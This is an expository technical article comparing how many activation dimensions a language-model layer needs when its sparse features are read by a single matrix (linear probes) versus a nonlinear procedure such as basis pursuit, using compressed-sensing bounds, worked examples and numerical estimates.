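# Linear versus nonlinear decoding of sparse features: what it costs to read every feature with one matrix multiply

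## What does it mean for a layer to store features and for a decoder to read them?

A language model turns a text into long lists of numbers, at least one for each of its layers, and computes its output from them. Researchers try to find out which properties of the text these numbers represent, such as whether it is a question or whether it mentions a cat. They can read the properties off a list with one fixed matrix multiplication, which is *linear decoding*, or with some other procedure, such as a search for the fewest properties that would account for the numbers, which is *nonlinear decoding*. Either way, a list of a few thousand numbers can represent a million properties, as long as any one text has only a few of them. The list's length has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of properties present at once if the decoder is a good nonlinear procedure, but roughly with the square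 of that number if it is a single matrix that must work on every text.

The proportional rule comes from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng proved the squared rule in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Conference on Learning Theory, 2026). They showed that about the square is enough and that no choice of matrices does much better.

### Storing features

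In a layer with d neurons, each neuron has an activation, a number that depends on the text, and the d activations form a vector x. A *feature* is a property of the text with a numerical value, such as 1 if the text mentions a cat and 0 if it does not, or a degree of positive sentiment between −1 and 1. Garg and colleagues define a feature as a function from texts to numbers, so a feature exists whether or not any model uses it. If there are m features, their values z₁, …, z_m for a given text form a second vector z, which is usually much longer than x.

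Most of those values are zero. A soup recipe, for example, doesn't mention chess openings, tax law or almost anything else a feature could represent. A vector z is *k-sparse* if at most k of its entries are nonzero, and the features with nonzero values are called *active*.

How do the feature values get into the activations? The usual assumption is that every feature i has its own vector a_i in the d-dimensional space, its *representation vector*, and that the activations are the sum of these vectors, each scaled by the value of its feature:

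x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m.

With the representation vectors as the columns of a matrix A, this becomes x = Az. Garg and colleagues call this claim *linear representation*. It can hold however hard a feature is to compute from the text. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, and only the step from feature values to activations is linear. The best-known evidence for this linear step comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

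A space of d dimensions can hold only d mutually perpendicular vectors, but vastly more that are almost perpendicular. In *superposition*, a layer uses these almost perpendicular directions to store more recoverable features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues observed this in small networks that had to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network gave one dimension to each of the two most important features and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it kept four features, as two pairs of opposite vectors, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. They cautioned that it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. Four years later, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a long survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), found no study that had tested this directly by listing a trained network's features, fixing a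 tolerance and a decoder, and measuring how many features per dimension that decoder recovers.

### Reading them back

The simplest way to read feature i is to choose a *probe vector* b_i and use its inner product with the activations, ⟨b_i, x⟩, as the estimate of z_i. If the probe vectors are the columns of a matrix B, then Bᵀx contains all m estimates, and since x = Az, it equals BᵀAz. *Linear accessibility* means that some B makes every entry of BᵀAz differ from the corresponding entry of z by less than a tolerance ε. The same B must work for all inputs, regardless of which features are active.

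In interpretability work, a *linear probe* is a probe vector b_i that researchers fit from labelled examples. They run the model on texts with and without the feature, record the activations, and look for the b_i whose inner product with the activations best predicts the label. Garg and colleagues trace the practice to 2016 work on vision models, where properties such as the presence of a cat or a dog became easier to extract linearly in deeper layers. Researchers have since found probes for sentiment and the state of a board game, among other things.

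A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation vector as a sparse weighted sum of learned directions. Researchers hope that these directions match features of the model. The part called the encoder takes in activations and outputs feature estimates, so it *decodes* in the sense used here, and its weights serve as probe vectors. The part called the decoder holds the representation vectors. A standard SAE computes its estimates with one matrix multiplication followed by a simple cutoff, so it is much closer to a set of linear probes than to a search.

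The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" covers two claims, though many papers treat them as one. The first is that the layer stores features linearly, so x = Az. The second is that a linear decoder can read them, so BᵀAz is close to z for some B. Elhage and colleagues go from the first to the second in one sentence: "Linear representations make features 'linearly accessible.'" Their reason is that a layer consists of a linear map followed by a nonlinearity, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature and respond to it in a single step if the feature is stored linearly, but not if it is stored nonlinearly. Garg and colleagues quote this passage as an example of treating the two claims as equivalent.

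Elhage and colleagues also warn, in a figure caption in the same paper, that an inner-product readout suffers interference even with one active feature, and that the model must tolerate the interference or filter it out. Their sentence holds if "accessible" allows for some interference. It leaves open how much interference there is and how many dimensions it takes to keep it small, and the two claims differ on both points.

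(A warning about words, for anyone who goes to the literature. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, call features "ε-linearly represented" when a read-off vector estimates each of them within ε. That is linear *accessibility* in the terms of Garg and colleagues. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) keeps the older usage.)

### Interference

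Writing out the estimate of one feature shows where the trouble comes from. Substitute x = Az into ⟨b_i, x⟩ and separate the term for feature i from the others:

estimate of z_i = z_i⟨b_i, a_i⟩ + Σ_{j≠i} z_j⟨b_i, a_j⟩.

The first term is the signal, and a sensible probe has ⟨b_i, a_i⟩ close to 1. The sum is the *interference*. Only active features contribute to it, each in proportion to its value and to the inner product between its representation vector and the probe for feature i. If the cat probe has an inner product of 0.1 with the representation vector for "dog", a text about dogs raises the cat reading by 0.1 whether or not there is a cat in it. Several such contributions may cancel, or they may all have the same sign and add up.

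When m is no larger than d and the representation vectors are linearly independent, we can remove the interference by choosing each probe perpendicular to every representation vector but its own. When m is larger than d, the vectors cannot be linearly independent, so some interference remains whatever probes we choose.

### Three features in a plane

Let d = 2 and m = 3, and take three unit vectors 120° apart: a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−½, √3/2) and a₃ = (−½, −√3/2). Any two have inner product −½. One feature is active at a time, and it can take any value between −1 and 1.

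Suppose feature 1 is active with value 1, so that z = (1, 0, 0) and x = a₁. The obvious linear decoder uses the representation vectors themselves as probes, that is B = A. Its estimates are

Aᵀx = (1, −½, −½).

The decoder reads feature 1 correctly as 1, but it reads each of the two absent features as −1/2 instead of 0. Multiplying every probe by 2/3 changes the readings to (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). Each reading is now off by 1/3, so the largest error has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3.

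No other choice does better, even if the representation vectors can be redesigned along with the probes. Let BᵀA = I − E, where I is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and E holds the errors. Up to sign, the entry E_ij is the error in the estimate of feature i when feature j alone is active with value 1. Any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so there are numbers v₁, v₂, v₃, not all zero, with v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + v₃a₃ = 0. Then Av = 0, so (I − E)v = 0 and v = Ev. If v_i is the entry of v with the largest absolute value, then v_i = E_i1v₁ + E_i2v₂ + E_i3v₃. If all three of those E's were smaller than 1/3 in size, the sum would be smaller in size than v_i, which is impossible, so some entry of E is at least 1/3 in size. Adding a constant to the estimates does not help, because feature j may have the value −1 as well as 1, and a constant that reduces the error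 for one value increases it for the other.

A decoder that can use the fact that only one feature is active has no error. The three representation vectors lie on three different lines that meet only at the origin, so the decoder can find which line x lies on and read the feature's value from x's position along it. This recovers every value between −1 and 1 exactly. The same A stores the features in both cases, and x contains everything needed to recover z, so the error of 1/3 comes entirely from restricting the decoder to a matrix multiply.

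However, the exactness depends on sparsity. If two features can be active at once, z = (1, 1, 0) gives x = a₁ + a₂ = −a₃. Feature 3 alone at the value −1 gives the same x, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

With m features in fewer than m dimensions, the argument about E shows only that the error is at least 1/m, which is negligible when m is a million. Proving a useful bound for large m requires stronger methods.

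### What has to be fixed before asking how many

Shi and colleagues remark that two bounds that appear to conflict often hold for different choices of decoder, inputs and permitted error. In the plane, the choice of decoder made the difference between 1/3 and 0. The inputs and the permitted error matter just as much, which is easier to see with concrete sizes. Let the width be d = 4,096, which is common for a mid-sized language model, the number of features m = 1,000,000, and the permitted error ε = 0.5. A million features is reasonable, since according to Shi and colleagues, researchers have trained SAEs with 16 million learned directions on GPT-4 and 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet, although the trainers chose those numbers and they aren't counts of the models' features. The tolerance suits yes-or-no features because, if every error stays below 0.5, a cutoff at 0.5 separates present features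 from absent ones.

With the same three vectors in the plane, a simple nonlinear decoder is enough if the active feature takes only non-negative values. The decoder computes Aᵀx and replaces every negative number with zero, an operation called ReLU. When feature 1 has the value 1, the estimates (1, −½, −½) become (1, 0, 0), and Shi and colleagues note that the recovery is exact at every strength. If feature 1 has the value −1, the same decoder turns (−1, ½, ½) into (0, ½, ½), which misses the active feature and gives nonzero values for two absent ones.

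A more consequential choice is whether the guarantee covers all inputs. A *uniform guarantee* bounds the error for every k-sparse z, with the same matrices throughout. A *typical-input guarantee* bounds it with high probability, so the decoder may fail on some inputs. Another small example from Shi and colleagues shows the difference. Two yes-or-no features are stored in a single dimension as x = z₁ − z₂, and each is present independently with probability p. A ReLU decoder reads a positive x as feature 1 and a negative x as feature 2. It is wrong only when both are present, and at p = 0.01 it accounts for about 99% of the variance of each feature. The best linear decoder accounts for only 50%, however small p is. But no decoder can have a useful uniform guarantee here, because x is 0 both when the two features are absent and when they are both present, so every decoder is off by at least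 1/2 on one of those two inputs.

A linear decoder needs about k times as many dimensions to guarantee accurate readings on every input as it does to guarantee them with high probability for a fixed set of active features. The preprint *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that a number of dimensions proportional to k log m is enough for one matrix to read all features within ε with high probability, if the representation vectors point in random directions and the set of active features is chosen without looking at them. Fewer dimensions are enough in this case because interference partly cancels. When k active features each contribute interference of size μ with haphazard signs, the total is typically around √k times μ. A uniform guarantee also has to cover the input on which all the signs agree, where the total is k times μ.

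The right guarantee depends on what the readings are for. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which occur together so often that a little interference between them may even help. Someone who wants to detect "Christmas in July" cannot rely on features occurring in their usual combinations, and the same is largely true of someone who probes a model for rare and dangerous behaviour.

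Garg and colleagues look at the largest error in any single feature. Linear decoding looks much worse if we instead add up the squared errors over all features and average over inputs. Suppose that the feature values are uncorrelated, with mean zero and equal variance. Since BᵀA has rank at most d, a result that Shi and colleagues set out implies that every linear decoder leaves at least (m − d)/m of the total variance unexplained, which is 99.6% with the sizes above. Reading with Aᵀ is even worse. For unit-length representation vectors, its total squared error is at least 243 times the total variance of the features, while always answering zero would give an error equal to the total variance.

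Yet when only a handful of features are active, the same kind of decoder can keep every error below 0.5. The total squared error is still large because nearly a million absent features each get a small false reading, and the squares of those readings add up. Someone who uses one probe to read one feature encounters only that feature's error.

A weaker requirement than either is that some cutoff separates inputs with the feature from inputs without it, however narrow the gap. Hänni and colleagues reject this as too weak for a theory of computation, because a later layer may be unable to combine two features that have very narrow gaps. Features whose estimates are accurate to within ε do not have this problem.

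### The two bounds

Take the strictest version of the question, with an error bound that holds for every k-sparse z and every feature. For a nonlinear decoder the classical answer is that

d ≈ C · k log(m/k)

dimensions are enough, where C is a constant. The decoder considers all feature vectors that would produce the observed x and picks the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values. For a suitable A, and without noise, this returns z exactly.

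For a linear decoder with entries of z between −1 and 1, Garg and colleagues prove that

d ≈ C · k² log m / ε²

dimensions are enough, with a different constant C. They also prove that every pair of matrices A and B needs at least on the order of (k² / log k) · log(m/k) dimensions when ε stays fixed. The proof requires ε to exceed √5 · k^(3/2)/√m, which for a million features and ε = 0.5 holds up to k = 36.

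In both formulas, the number of features m appears only inside a logarithm. With k and ε fixed, m can therefore grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so superposition is still possible with linear decoding. However, linear decoding reduces k, the number of features that can be active together. Doubling k takes about twice as many neurons with a nonlinear decoder and about four times as many with a linear one.

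Setting both constants to 1 gives a rough sense of scale, though the theorems don't justify that choice. With 4,096 neurons, a million features and a tolerance of 0.5, the formula for the nonlinear decoder then allows about 545 active features at once, and the formula for the linear decoder allows 8.

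## How many dimensions are needed when the decoder may be nonlinear?

If the decoder can be any procedure, recovery fails only when two different k-sparse feature vectors produce the same activations. If Az = Az′ for two such vectors z and z′, then A(z − z′) = 0. Because z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, some set of at most 2k representation vectors is linearly dependent. So if every 2k representation vectors are linearly independent, no two k-sparse feature vectors produce the same activations. The converse also holds, because given a linear dependency among 2k representation vectors, moving k of its terms to the other side of the equation gives two different k-sparse feature vectors with the same activations.

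Random vectors in 2k dimensions meet this condition with probability 1, so d = 2k is enough. With 4,096 neurons, up to 2,048 features can be active at once, whether the layer stores a million features or a billion.

This decoder is impractical because it must in general search through the possible sets of k active features until it finds one that accounts for x (Donoho and Tanner, 2005, *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension*). With a million features and k = 8, there are about 2.5 × 10⁴³ such sets. There is probably no general shortcut, since finding the sparsest solution of a system of linear equations is NP-hard (Candes and Tao, 2004, *Decoding by Linear Programming*).

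Tiny errors in the activations can also make the decoder report the wrong features. For example, when k = 1 and d = 2, two dimensions are enough to identify one active feature out of a million, because a million unit vectors in a plane can all lie on different lines. But at least two of those lines must be within 0.00018 degrees of each other. The activations for those two features differ by about three millionths, so an error of two millionths can make the decoder report the wrong one. Rounding the activations to 16 bits, as is common in language models, causes much larger errors.

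### Restricted isometry

A usable decoder therefore needs more than different activations for different inputs. The activations must also be far apart when the inputs are far apart. Candes and Tao express this with a number δ_s, the smallest number for which

(1 − δ_s)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Az‖² ≤ (1 + δ_s)‖z‖²

holds for every s-sparse z, where ‖z‖ is the ordinary length of the vector z. A matrix has the *restricted isometry property* if δ_s is well below 1 for the sparsity s that matters. An isometry is a map that preserves lengths. With more features than neurons, A cannot preserve all lengths, because it sends many nonzero vectors to zero, but it can approximately preserve the lengths of sparse vectors.

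The difference between two k-sparse inputs is 2k-sparse, so ‖Az − Az′‖ is at least √(1 − δ_2k) times ‖z − z′‖. If δ_2k = 0.2, the distance between the activations is at least 89% of the distance between the inputs. In the crowded plane, δ₂ is below 1 by at most 5 × 10⁻¹². Different 1-sparse inputs still have different activations, but the guaranteed distance between those activations is at most about 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ times the distance between the inputs.

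*Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements* (Candes, Romberg and Tao, 2005) lists several kinds of random matrix that have the property with overwhelming probability. The simplest has independent Gaussian entries with variance 1/d, and another has entries that are +1/√d or −1/√d with equal probability. For both kinds, d needs to be only a constant times k log(m/k).

A counting argument explains the formula. Fix one vector z of length 1. With Gaussian entries, ‖Az‖² is the average of d independent squared standard normal variables. Its mean is 1, and the probability that it misses 1 by more than δ is at most 2e^(−cδ²d) for some constant c. Now fix a set of s features instead of a single vector. A grid of C^s vectors, with C another constant, covers the possible combinations of these features finely enough that if A roughly preserves the lengths of the grid vectors,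 it roughly preserves all of them. Finally, there are at most (em/s)^s ways to choose the s features. The probability that anything goes wrong is therefore at most

(em/s)^s · C^s · 2e^(−cδ²d),

and this is tiny once d exceeds a constant times s log(m/s)/δ². The factor log(m/s) comes from the number of possible sets of active features. Each additional dimension reduces the probability of failure by a constant factor, so the number of dimensions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of sets.

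### Basis pursuit

Restricted isometry takes care of small errors but not of the search. For that, Candes and Tao use *basis pursuit*, the smallest-sum decoder behind the k log(m/k) rule, which was already in use in signal processing. It picks the z′ that minimizes

|z′₁| + |z′₂| + … + |z′_m|, subject to Az′ = x.

This is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers can solve efficiently without going through sets of features. The absolute values are essential. For the three vectors in the plane with feature 1 active, the candidates are (1 + t, t, t) for every number t. The sum of absolute values is smallest at t = 0, which gives the right answer, (1, 0, 0). Minimizing the sum of squares instead gives t = −1/3 and the estimates (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), the same as the best linear decoder. The two match because the minimizer of the sum of squares is always a linear function of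 x.

Why does basis pursuit return z exactly? Let ẑ be its answer and h = ẑ − z the error, and let T be the set of the k active features. The true z is one of the candidates, so the sum of absolute values for ẑ is no larger than the sum for z. Going from z to ẑ can lower the sum only on T, and by no more than the total size of h there. Outside T, where z is zero, every nonzero entry of h increases the sum. Hence

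Σ_{j∉T} |h_j| ≤ Σ_{j∈T} |h_j|.

So at least half of the total size of the error h falls on k of the million features. An error this concentrated behaves almost like a sparse vector, and a matrix with restricted isometry doesn't map nonzero sparse vectors to zero. But Ah must be zero, because ẑ and z produce the same activations, so h must be zero too.

The word "almost" needs some care, and Candes and colleagues deal with it as follows. Sort the entries of h outside T from largest to smallest and cut them into groups of 3k. Let h₀ be the part of h on T and the first group, which has at most 4k nonzero entries. Every entry of a group is at most as large as the average entry of the group before it, and it follows that the lengths of all the remaining groups add up to at most ‖h₀‖/√3. Applying the two sides of the restricted isometry condition gives

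0 = ‖Ah‖ ≥ √(1 − δ_4k) · ‖h₀‖ − √(1 + δ_3k) · ‖h₀‖/√3.

If δ_4k is 0.2, then δ_3k is at most 0.2 as well, and the right-hand side is at least (0.89 − 0.63)‖h₀‖. So h₀ must be zero, and by the inequality above the rest of h is zero too. The argument works whenever δ_3k + 3δ_4k < 2.

Nearly the same argument works when the activations contain an error e of length at most η, so that x = Az + e. The decoder then accepts every candidate whose activations are within η of x. With δ_4k = 0.2, the decoder's answer is within 8.82η of the true z, so no single feature value is off by more than that. No decoder can do fundamentally better. Candes and colleagues compare this decoder with one that knows in advance which features are active, which still has an error of about η.

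They also allow for inputs that are only approximately sparse, with k large values and many small ones. The additional error is at most a constant times the sum of the absolute values of the small ones, divided by √k. This is probably the more realistic case for a language model, where a text could be slightly relevant to many features.

### Is the logarithm necessary?

If inputs are exactly k-sparse and activations have no error, 2k dimensions are enough, without the factor log(m/k). The factor is needed when the decoder must also handle small additional feature values. *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery* (Do Ba, Indyk and colleagues, 2011) considers decoders whose total absolute error is always at most a constant C times the total size of the values outside the k largest. It proves that any matrix and decoder with this guarantee need at least on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions.

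The idea is to find many inputs that any such decoder must tell apart and to show that they don't fit into a low-dimensional space. Coding theory guarantees a collection of roughly (m/4k)^(k/2) vectors, each with k ones and zeros elsewhere, such that any two differ in at least k places. Each vector is the center of a small ball of inputs that differ from it by at most γk in total, where γ = 1/(3 + 2C).

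If the matrix A mapped points from two different balls to the same activations, the decoder would have to give one answer for both. The guarantee puts this answer within (1 + C)γk of the center of either ball, so the two centers would be less than k apart, which contradicts the choice of the collection. The images of the balls under A are therefore disjoint. They are also copies of one shape in d dimensions, and they all fit into a copy of that shape that is 1 + 1/γ = 4 + 2C times as large. Enlarging a shape by a factor of 4 + 2C multiplies its volume by (4 + 2C)^d, so there is room for at most (4 + 2C)^d of them. Taking logarithms gives

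d ≥ (k/2) · log(m/4k) / log(4 + 2C).

This determines how fast d must grow but is little help with actual sizes. For d = 4,096, m = 1,000,000 and C = 3, it excludes only k above about 4,800, while the requirement that d be at least 2k already excludes k above 2,048.

Using a different proof, Do Ba and colleagues show that the same growth rate is necessary even if A is random and the decoder only has to succeed with probability 3/4 on each input. They construct inputs that contain a message of about k log(m/k) log m bits, which any successful decoder would reveal. After suitable rounding, each of the d activations carries only about log m bits, so at least about k log(m/k) activations are necessary. This bound requires the small values to be chosen adversarially. If they are instead spread at random over all the features, a number of dimensions proportional to k is enough again.

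The logarithm also arises because the features are stored linearly. A layer with no restriction on how it stores features could list the k largest values and their positions, which takes 2k numbers.

### Why older proofs stopped at the square root of d

Before 2004, most guarantees for basis pursuit relied on *coherence*, the largest absolute inner product μ between two different unit-length representation vectors. Coherence is easy to compute, and a low value means that no two features are easy to confuse. Candes and colleagues cite a guarantee of this type, by Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov, under which stable recovery works for

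k ≤ (1/μ + 1)/4.

But μ can't be very small when there are many more features than dimensions. The Welch bound, a classical inequality about unit vectors, implies that μ is then at least about 1/√d. A million vectors in 4,096 dimensions have a coherence of at least 0.0156, so the guarantee covers at most k = 16, however the vectors are arranged. Random vectors have a coherence of about 0.11, which lowers the limit to k = 2. The limit grows only like √d, so doubling the number of active features takes four times as many dimensions, as it does for a linear decoder.

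For random vectors, this limit came from the proof, not from basis pursuit. A proof from coherence has to assume that all the inner products are as large as μ and that their effects add up, which gives only δ_s ≤ (s − 1)μ for s vectors. In a random matrix, the inner products vary in size and sign and largely cancel, so δ_s grows roughly like √s instead of s. Restricted isometry measures the combined effect of the s vectors directly, so a proof based on it covers values of k up to a constant times d/log(m/d), with the same matrix and the same decoder.

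The k² log m/ε² bound for linear decoding also comes from multiplying k by a coherence. As Shi and colleagues remark, the limits of a coherence argument alone would not rule out a better construction. That requires a lower bound that covers every choice of A and B. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng proved such a bound, so no better proof will reduce the number of dimensions that linear decoders need to k log(m/k).

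### How many active features in practice?

The early restricted isometry proofs have much better growth rates than the coherence proofs but terrible constants. For layers with half as many neurons as features, Candes and Tao could guarantee recovery only for k up to 0.00023m. With 4,096 neurons and 8,192 features, that guarantee covers only one active feature. They called these numbers "overly pessimistic". In their experiments at the same ratio, recovery was exact until about 17% of the features were active, which would be almost 1,400 of the 8,192.

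Donoho and Tanner found much sharper numbers by turning the question into geometry. The vectors z whose entries have absolute values summing to at most 1 form a polytope, the many-dimensional analogue of an octahedron. Each of its faces corresponds to a set of active features and their signs. The matrix A projects this polytope into d dimensions, where some faces remain on the surface and others end up inside. Basis pursuit recovers z exactly if and only if the face containing z, once z is rescaled to lie on the polytope's surface, is still a face of the projected polytope. (For the three vectors in the plane, an octahedron becomes a hexagon. All six corners survive, so one active feature is always recoverable, but only six of the twelve edges do.) Recovery therefore depends on which features are active and on their signs, but not on the size of their values.

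Counting inputs that basis pursuit can recover is then the same as counting faces that survive a random projection. For m much larger than d, with natural logarithms, Donoho and Tanner derive two thresholds:

- almost all sets of active features and signs: k ≈ d / (2 ln(m/d));
- every set of active features and signs: k ≈ d / (2e ln(m/(d√π))).

For 4,096 neurons and a million features, the first formula, which covers almost all inputs, gives 373 active features, and the second, which covers every input, gives 153. Donoho and Tanner report that the first is already close to the true threshold at such sizes, but the second approaches it slowly from above, so 153 is too high. Solving the equations behind the second formula numerically gives about 107. The rough figure of 545, which came from setting the constant in k log(m/k) to 1, was too high for both kinds of guarantee.

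The threshold of 107 is safe but not necessarily the highest possible. Below it, a random matrix works for every input with overwhelming probability. Above it, the expected number of lost faces grows without limit, but a few bad matrices could account for this growth. *Living on the edge* (2013), a later paper on such thresholds, accordingly describes Donoho's bound for all sparse vectors as a sufficient number of dimensions. It adds that numerical experiments suggest the bound for typical inputs is sharp.

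The ratio between the two thresholds approaches e (about 2.7) as m/d grows, and is about 3.5 at these sizes. So guaranteeing recovery for every input multiplies the number of dimensions by a fairly small factor with basis pursuit, but by about k with a linear decoder. Donoho and Tanner consider the higher threshold the relevant one in practice and argue that experiments cannot reveal the lower one, because random test inputs would almost never include one of the rare failures.

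Both figures are for exact recovery from activations without noise, so they don't depend on the tolerance of 0.5. Donoho and Tanner expect small departures from exact sparsity to do little harm, because basis pursuit is stable, but they give no thresholds for noisy activations. The figures also assume that the representation vectors are random. Basis pursuit needs all of these vectors, in the matrix A, while a linear probe needs only labelled examples of its own feature. For a trained model, researchers would first have to find A, which Shi and colleagues treat as a separate problem, and then check that it has a property such as restricted isometry.

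## How many dimensions are enough when the decoder is one matrix multiply?

With a linear decoder, any interference stays in the estimate because no later step removes it. Keeping errors small on every input therefore requires choosing A and B so that they produce little interference.

Garg and colleagues prove their upper bound with the simplest choice, B = A, so each feature's representation vector, which has length 1, is also its probe. The signal term is then exactly z_i, and the error is the interference, Σ_{j≠i} z_j⟨a_i, a_j⟩. At most k terms in this sum are nonzero. In absolute value, each feature value is at most 1 and each inner product is at most μ, the coherence of A, so the error is at most kμ. If μ is below ε/k, every feature's error is below ε, whichever features are active.

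For the three vectors in the plane with one active feature, this bound is exact, since the coherence and the largest error are both 1/2. With four active features and a tolerance of 0.5, the coherence must be below 0.125. If four features at full strength each have an inner product of 0.12 with an inactive fifth, the fifth gets a reading of 0.48, just below the cutoff.

The remaining question is how many dimensions m unit vectors need if all their pairwise inner products must be smaller than ε/k.

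### Random signs

Coin flips are good enough to choose the vectors. Let each entry of A be +1/√d or −1/√d with equal probability, independently of the others. Every column then has length exactly 1, since the squares of its d entries are all 1/d. The inner product of two columns is

⟨a_i, a_j⟩ = (X₁ + X₂ + … + X_d)/d,

where X_l is +1 if the two columns have the same sign in position l and −1 if they don't. These are d independent coin flips, so their average is typically around 1/√d in size, which is 1/64 or about 0.016 for 4,096 neurons. A much larger average is possible but very unlikely. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent bounded quantities, gives

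P(|⟨a_i, a_j⟩| ≥ μ) ≤ 2e^(−dμ²/2).

For d = 4,096 and μ = 0.125, the right-hand side is 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴.

That is the probability for one pair of features, and a million features form about 500 billion pairs. The probability that at least one pair goes wrong is no larger than the sum of the probabilities for the individual pairs (the union bound). There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so

P(some pair has an inner product of μ or more) ≤ m²e^(−dμ²/2).

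Whenever the right-hand side is below 1, at least one matrix of signs must have coherence below μ. This happens once dμ²/2 exceeds 2 ln m. Setting μ = ε/k gives the condition

d > 4k² ln m / ε²,

which is the upper bound with its constant filled in.

For a million features and a tolerance of 0.5, the formula asks for 3,537 dimensions at k = 4 and 5,526 at k = 5. A layer with 4,096 neurons is therefore guaranteed to handle four active features. (The earlier figure of eight came from setting the constant to 1. The actual constant is 4, and because k enters as a square, this halves the answer.)

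At k = 4, the matrix is also easy to find. With 4,096 neurons, a random sign matrix fails with probability at most 1.3%, and anyone can check a given matrix by computing all the pairwise inner products. Restricted isometry, the property behind the guarantees for basis pursuit, can't be checked this simply because it concerns every set of active features, not just every pair.

The proof also shows where each factor in the formula comes from. The total error from the k interfering features can be at most ε, so each may contribute only ε/k. Each inner product is an average of d coin flips, which shrinks only like 1/√d, so making it k times smaller takes k² times as many dimensions. For the same reason, halving ε takes four times as many. The logarithm comes from the number of pairs of features, which is about m²/2. The probability that a given pair fails falls exponentially with d, so d only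 has to grow in proportion to the logarithm of m².

Bounding each pair of features separately somewhat overestimates the number of dimensions needed. The proof allows for a feature whose inner products with k others are all as large as the largest among 500 billion pairs, but in a random matrix these extreme pairs are scattered over different features. A tighter bound comes from applying Hoeffding's inequality to the sum of k contributions, and the union bound to every choice of a feature, k others and their signs. For k = 5, this lowers the requirement from 5,526 dimensions to about 3,260, so 4,096 neurons are enough for five active features but still too few for six.

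The finer count also gives k², but for a different reason. The sum of k random contributions is typically only √k times as large as one of them, which accounts for one factor of k in the number of dimensions. The other factor comes from the union bound, which now covers roughly m^k sets of features, and the logarithm of m^k is k ln m. Vompa's guarantee is for a set of active features chosen in advance, so it doesn't have to cover all these sets and needs only about k log m dimensions.

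### Exponentially many features, but few at a time

Solving the formula for m shows how many features a layer of a given width can hold:

m ≈ e^(ε²d/4k²).

Garg and colleagues see this exponential growth as theoretical support for superposition. With 4,096 neurons and a tolerance of 0.5, the formula allows about 6 × 10²⁷ features if two can be active at once. With four active, the limit drops to 9 million, and with six it drops to about 1,200, fewer than the number of neurons.

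A layer can represent many features if only a few are active at a time, because inactive features cause no interference. Each feature's representation vector only has to be nearly perpendicular to all the others, and in thousands of dimensions almost any two random directions are nearly perpendicular. So at k = 4, representing ten times as many features takes only about 590 more neurons, and doubling the number of neurons squares the number of features the layer can represent.

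An active feature interferes with the readings of nearly all the others. Each contribution is small, but a uniform guarantee must cover the case where they add up, and the only remedy is to make all of them smaller. This takes many more neurons, because the typical inner product falls only as one over the square root of the number of neurons.

For any fixed meaning of "almost", a high-dimensional space has room for exponentially many almost perpendicular directions. This is the usual informal argument for superposition, but Shi and colleagues point out that it doesn't by itself guarantee that a decoder can recover sums of those directions. If inner products can be as large as 0.1, ten active features can raise the reading of an absent feature to 1, the same as that of a fully present one. So the directions have to be closer to perpendicular as the number of active features, k, increases.

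Shi and colleagues use the Welch bound, the lower limit on coherence from the previous section, to show that a guarantee of the form kμ ≤ ε needs at least on the order of k²/ε² dimensions when there are at least twice as many features as dimensions. With a million features and 4,096 neurons, no arrangement of the vectors gives such a guarantee for k above 32.

The formula also stops being useful when k is large. A layer with as many neurons as features (d = m) can give every feature its own neuron, with A and B both the identity matrix. There is then no interference and no limit on k. This layout needs fewer dimensions than the formula gives whenever 4k² ln m/ε² exceeds m. For a million features and a tolerance of 0.5, that happens from k = 68 onwards.

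With the width fixed at 4,096 neurons, the pairwise formula allows about 28,000 features at k = 5 but only 1,200 at k = 6, fewer than the trivial layout's 4,096. Garg and colleagues say they are mainly interested in values of k up to the order of log m. For a million features, the natural logarithm of m is about 14, and the formula requires roughly 43,000 neurons for 14 active features. That is far fewer than the million neurons the trivial layout would need, but about ten times the width in the running case.

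### The same matrices in data streaming

Computer scientists who work on data streams had already used these matrices for a different purpose. Suppose several servers each hold a database, and we want to know how often each possible record occurs across all of them. The list z of these frequencies may be far too long to send, so each server multiplies its own list by the same fixed matrix A, which has few rows, and sends the short result, called a *linear sketch*. Because the map is linear, the sum of the sketches is Az, the sketch of the combined list. The remaining task is to estimate any single entry of z from Az, which is also the task of a linear probe.

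Nelson, Nguyễn and Woodruff (2012), in *On Deterministic Sketching and Streaming for Sparse Recovery and Norm Estimation*, studied this problem with a uniform guarantee. They call a matrix *incoherent* if its columns have length 1 and no two of them have an inner product above μ in absolute value. For any such matrix, they proved that the estimate AᵀAz satisfies

|error in entry i| ≤ μ · Σ_{j≠i} |z_j|

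for every vector z. The proof is a single line, the same decomposition into a signal and a sum of interference terms. They also noted that random sign matrices with a number of rows proportional to log m/μ² are incoherent.

For a k-sparse z with entries between −1 and 1, the sum is at most k, so setting μ = ε/k keeps the error to at most ε with a number of rows proportional to k² log m/ε². The upper bound was therefore available in 2012, in another field's terms. Garg and colleagues describe their random matrices as standard, and the lower bound is the more original part of their work.

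People who work on data streams wanted a guarantee for all inputs because the servers may react to the estimates they receive. Their later data then depend on A, and a guarantee for inputs chosen independently of A no longer applies. If a fresh random matrix only has to work with high probability on any one given input, Nelson and colleagues note that about log m/μ rows are enough, which is k log m/ε in the notation used here. The guarantee for all inputs needs k/ε times as many rows.

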